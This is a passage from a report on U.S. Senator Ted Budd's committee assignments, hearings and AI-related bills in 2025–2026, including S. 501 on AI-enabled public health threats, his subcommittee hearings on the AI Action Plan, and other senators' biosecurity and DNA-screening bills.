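Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 elections, so Budd began the 119th Congress in the majority. He kept his seats on Armed Services, Commerce and Small Business, left HELP, and joined the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy but cannot approve bills. His office's January 3 announcement, *Senator Ted Budd Receives Committee Assignments for 119th Congress* (2025), does not mention HELP, and Budd does not appear to have explained the change publicly. Party leaders and seniority largely decide who gets which seat, so leaving HELP may not have been his choice.

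On January 27 the majority leader, John Thune, also put him on the Select Committee on Intelligence, in the seat Marco Rubio had left to become secretary of state. Budd may have known in early January that the seat would soon open, but nothing public connects the seat with his departure from HELP. In *Senator Ted Budd Joins Intelligence Committee* (2025), from his office, Budd said he wanted the intelligence agencies to give decision-makers objective analysis and to protect Americans' privacy. He did not mention biological weapons or AI.

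### Biological and AI threats in the new assignments

The Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies that investigate whether foreign governments or terrorists are developing biological weapons and how rival countries use AI. Its members can question officials about classified findings and help write the bill that authorizes the agencies' work. The committee meets mostly in private, so little of Budd's work there is public.

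Budd stayed on the Armed Services subcommittees on personnel, cybersecurity, and emerging threats and capabilities, and joined one that handles Army and Air Force equipment. The emerging threats subcommittee covers military research, special operations, and the Pentagon's defenses against weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. The cybersecurity subcommittee matters for AI because models that write software can also help people break into computer systems. In *Senator Budd Receives Armed Services Subcommittee Assignments for 119th Congress* (2025), from his office, Budd described plans to support special operations forces and defend the country against cyberattacks, and again did not mention biological threats.

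These seats give him some influence over how the government detects and deters an attacker, but much less over hospitals, civilian vaccines and state health departments, which fall under the HELP Committee and were the subject of his AI bill.

### The strategy bill returns as S. 501

Budd and Markey reintroduced that bill on February 10, 2025. The U.S. Senate text of S. 501 keeps the 180-day deadline and the duties that S. 2346 would have given HHS. It also keeps the earlier bill's weaknesses, including the omission of chemical weapons. Budd's office again presented the bill as covering chemical weapons in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025).

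Budd's argument hardly changed either. His office cited the same two studies as in 2023 and repeated the wrong date for one of them. The only new evidence was a Wall Street Journal report from that month, which said the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack".

The report concerned a product that anyone could use, which made the danger seem more immediate. But instructions can be wrong, incomplete or already available elsewhere, and the line that Budd's office quoted doesn't show whether these were. It also linked the bill to competition with China, the main theme of Budd's later work on AI.

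Markey's companion bill on risk assessment does not seem to have been reintroduced. His office's 2025 announcement, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, covers only the strategy bill.

S. 501 went to HELP, which Budd had just left, so he had to rely on its members to take up his proposal. By June 2026 the Senate had taken no recorded action on the bill since the referral, and there was no sign of a House version. Most bills stop at this stage, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of opposition. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

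### Chairman of a technology subcommittee

The new majority also made Budd chairman of the Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness. The subcommittee had six Republicans and five Democrats, with Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin as ranking member. Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the full committee.

The subcommittee held its first hearing of the Congress on September 10, 2025, on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan, published that July, called for faster innovation, more data centers and electric power, and exports of American AI. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates the plan.

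Budd argued that AI could raise productivity enough to help the country grow its way out of debt, provided it improved people's jobs and did not replace them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he said China was directing money to favored companies to lead the world in AI by 2030. This approach might have worked for solar panels and electric cars, he said, but AI changes too fast for officials to pick winners. He wanted Congress to remove obstacles and give companies "regulatory certainty".

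He also praised President Trump for rescinding President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he said many people feared would suffocate start-ups. That order had led to the National Academies' study of AI and biological threats, the subject of Budd's bill.

Budd also supported Cruz's Sandbox Act. The bill would let a company ask the government to waive or modify a federal rule that hindered an AI product. A waiver would last two years, and the company would have to agree in writing to reduce risks to health and consumers. Cruz said conduct that was illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, questioned whether the country needed such a federal program and whether Kratsios's office should run it.

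Budd's free-market case was mainly against regulation and the government choosing winners, but he accepted a large role for the government as customer and promoter. He wanted federal agencies to buy AI tools early, partly to encourage the market, and he supported a government program to promote exports. When he asked whether private companies or officials would lead in finding foreign customers, Kratsios replied that they would work "hand in glove".

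### Baldwin's reply on guardrails and research

Baldwin agreed that AI could improve weather forecasts, farming and medicine. But she said Congress had a responsibility to set "clear guardrails" that protect people's rights as well as innovation. She also accused the administration of undermining its own plan. She said it had canceled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in National Institutes of Health grants while promising to lead the world in a technology that depends on trained researchers.

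This directly challenged Budd's case, since private companies rely on discoveries and staff from publicly funded laboratories. Budd did not address it at the hearing, but he partly answered it in a June 2026 interview with *Scientific American* (Cameron, 2026, *Ted Budd*). He agreed that the government should fund basic research that companies will not, but said it had wasted money on "politically charged programs" and that a reset was overdue. "The fix isn't to gut federal science funding," he said, but to restore accountability. He named no program that deserved to lose its grant, so his answer doesn't show which of the cuts Baldwin listed he would defend.

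### Who raised biosecurity

Budd did not mention biological threats in his opening remarks or his questions. He asked Kratsios how the plan was progressing, what an American package of AI exports would contain, what the United States would lose if other nations chose Chinese technology, and who would arrange the sales. He is not among the five senators whose written questions appear in the transcript.

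Of the 14 senators who spoke, only Blunt Rochester raised biosecurity. She noted that it was a priority in the Action Plan and asked how the administration would use centers such as a drug-manufacturing institute in Delaware. Kratsios said that several agencies could already test language models for biosecurity risks, then turned to using AI to make discoveries in biology, which he considered more important. Neither Budd nor Markey, the two sponsors of S. 501, followed up. Markey spent his time on electricity bills and political bias in chatbots.

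The hearing was a good opportunity for Budd to ask whether the administration supported his bill, although a hearing on a broad plan can cover many subjects and one omission would mean little by itself. He was chairing the hearing, with a senior White House official before him, seven months after he had said that the country should begin preparing for AI-generated weapons.

### State AI laws

Cruz and Kratsios wanted Congress to override state AI laws that they considered burdensome. Kratsios said that a patchwork of state rules favored large companies, which can afford "armies of lawyers", over small ones. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that other state laws might be affected too. He asked whether Michigan could lose federal money over its laws against sexual deepfakes, and Kratsios referred him to the agencies that award the money.

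Budd said nothing specific about whether federal law should override state AI laws. His call for regulatory certainty is consistent with a single national rule, as is his support in 2020 for a federal privacy standard to replace differing state laws. On July 1, 2025, however, he had voted with 98 other senators to strip a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from the Republicans' tax and spending bill. Cruz, the limit's main advocate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the vote is weak evidence of what either man wanted. Budd probably favors some federal limit on state laws, but it is unclear how broad he would make it.

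### The March 2026 hearing

Budd's second major AI hearing, on March 3, 2026, covered the use of AI in work, health care and industry. He expected AI to make factories safer, help doctors find cancer earlier and speed up the search for new drugs, according to his opening remarks in *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026), from his office.

This time he spent longer on people's fears. Some North Carolinians had told him they were worried about automation, and he said it was normal to worry about its effects on "your job, your children, and your community". He said Congress should listen and deal with possible harms so that the country could enjoy the benefits. He did not propose any specific protections.

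Budd had also become less confident in his view of China. In September he had said its top-down system was a handicap in a fast-moving field. In March he feared that this system, strong manufacturing and many open-source models would help China spread AI through its economy quickly. Both claims can be true, since a government may be bad at choosing inventions but good at getting factories to adopt them. But the second claim makes it harder to argue that leaving matters to private companies will be enough, especially as Budd cited studies showing that American businesses can lag behind Asian and even European ones in adopting AI.

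His office published several of his exchanges with the witnesses. He asked what data would help AI companies in health care. Giannikopoulos, a witness who discussed radiology, wanted scans and reports linked to what later happened to the patients, so that developers could learn things such as how often a certain kind of lung mass turns into cancer. Such records are sensitive. Budd had pressed a witness about privacy in contact-tracing apps in 2020, but the published exchanges from March contain no similar question.

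Budd also suggested to another witness, Dr. Shelton, that evidence of worker shortages in warehouses might make people more willing to accept robots there. Such evidence could reassure people in industries that can't fill their jobs, but it offers little to workers whose jobs a machine could do.

Biological threats again did not come up in his opening remarks or in the exchanges his office published. He mentioned AI-run laboratories only as a way to discover drugs.

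### Data and retraining

The questions about data related to Budd's own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Ready Data Act. Federal agencies hold huge collections of scientific and economic data, often in forms that are hard for AI developers to use. Budd told Cameron that he had introduced the bipartisan bill to "unlock" this data for American models. He reported no progress beyond its introduction, and it does not appear to have become law.

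Budd counts the PELL Act (Promoting Employment and Lifelong Learning Act) as a success. Pell Grants help students from lower-income families pay for college, and until recently most very short job-training courses did not qualify. His bill aimed to extend the grants to courses as short as eight weeks, so that workers could retrain quickly as AI changed the job market. Congress made the change through the July 2025 tax and spending law rather than by passing the PELL Act separately, though Budd told Cameron that his bill "was signed into law last year".

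The two measures follow from his belief that AI will help workers more than it harms them. In the same interview he recalled showing his employees a monthly financial statement he had made with an AI tool, and seeing concern on their faces. He was sure that AI would not replace workers if the country approached it thoughtfully. But he also said that retraining was needed to avoid "massive job displacement", which suggests that he takes the danger more seriously than one would think from his slogans.

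### Biosecurity bills from other members

Apart from S. 501, Budd's closest work to health security in these years was the Biomanufacturing Excellence Act. He introduced it with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Senator Coons's office (2025) announced it that November. The bill would create a national center where the government and companies develop better ways to make medicines. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose recommendations inspired the bill, said the center would focus on products important to national, economic and health security. Faster drug production would help in an epidemic of any origin, but it would not stop someone from using AI to start one.

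Other senators went further on prevention. On January 29, 2026, Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Budd's 2023 work on gene synthesis had ended in a committee bill that only recommended screening. The new bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee. Budd sits on both committees, but he was not an original sponsor of the bill and does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

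Screening matters because a dangerous design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the physical material. In June, leading AI companies and scientists asked Congress to make screening mandatory, while the bill "slowly moves its way through Congress" (Fortune, 2026). The White House then acted without a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a policy of November 5 requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It also warns that current screening tools might miss some sequences designed by AI.

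The Research Service gives three Senate bills as examples of possible next steps for Congress. Budd's bill, S. 501, is not among them, but the omission means little because the Research Service does not claim to list every proposal. S. 501 would fill a gap, since controls on DNA sales do not include a plan for how hospitals and health departments should respond if the controls fail.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed several federal bills on AI and biology, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). Budd did not introduce any of the three that the company supported in full:

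| Bill | Introduced by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | Senators Young, Padilla, Kim and Rounds | Give researchers central access to biological data |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Senators Young and Luján | Set standards for biological data used in AI |
| SCALE Biology Act | Representatives McClain Delaney, Obernolte, Lofgren and Moylan | Improve measurement in engineering biology and biomanufacturing |

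The second is easy to confuse with Budd's own data bill, which has a similar name but covers federal data in general.

OpenAI also supported a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to hire independent evaluators to check the safety of their models. Reuters did not name the act's sponsors. Budd does not appear to have said whether he would support such a requirement. It would put duties on the companies, which neither of his 2023 bills with Markey did.

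A year after Budd asked how Congress could clear the way for innovators, OpenAI, one of the largest of them, was asking for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's case for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He argued that the requirements should apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems, which would meet part of Budd's concern about start-ups. A company may have its own reasons to want national regulation, such as avoiding stricter state rules.

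### After the 2026 elections

Budd was not on the ballot in November 2026. Roy Cooper, a Democrat and former governor, won Thom Tillis's seat. When Cooper replaces Tillis in January 2027, Budd will become North Carolina's senior senator. The title reflects length of service and carries no committee power.

Budd is likely to lose power in his committees because Democrats are expected to control the new Senate. A Democrat would then chair his technology subcommittee, and Budd could become its ranking member or move elsewhere.

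A week after the vote, Budd was one of five Republicans who asked their party to postpone its Senate leadership elections until the undecided races were settled and the party had a plan for the next Congress (Weston, 2026, *Ted Budd joins call to delay Senate Republican leadership elections*). On the same day, he confirmed that he intends to seek a second term in 2028, saying, "Absolutely, I'm in" (Sivak, 2026, *Ted Budd to run for second Senate term in North Carolina*).

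Budd's committees for the 120th Congress had not been announced by early December. If S. 501 lapses and he introduces it a third time, it will probably go to the HELP Committee again.
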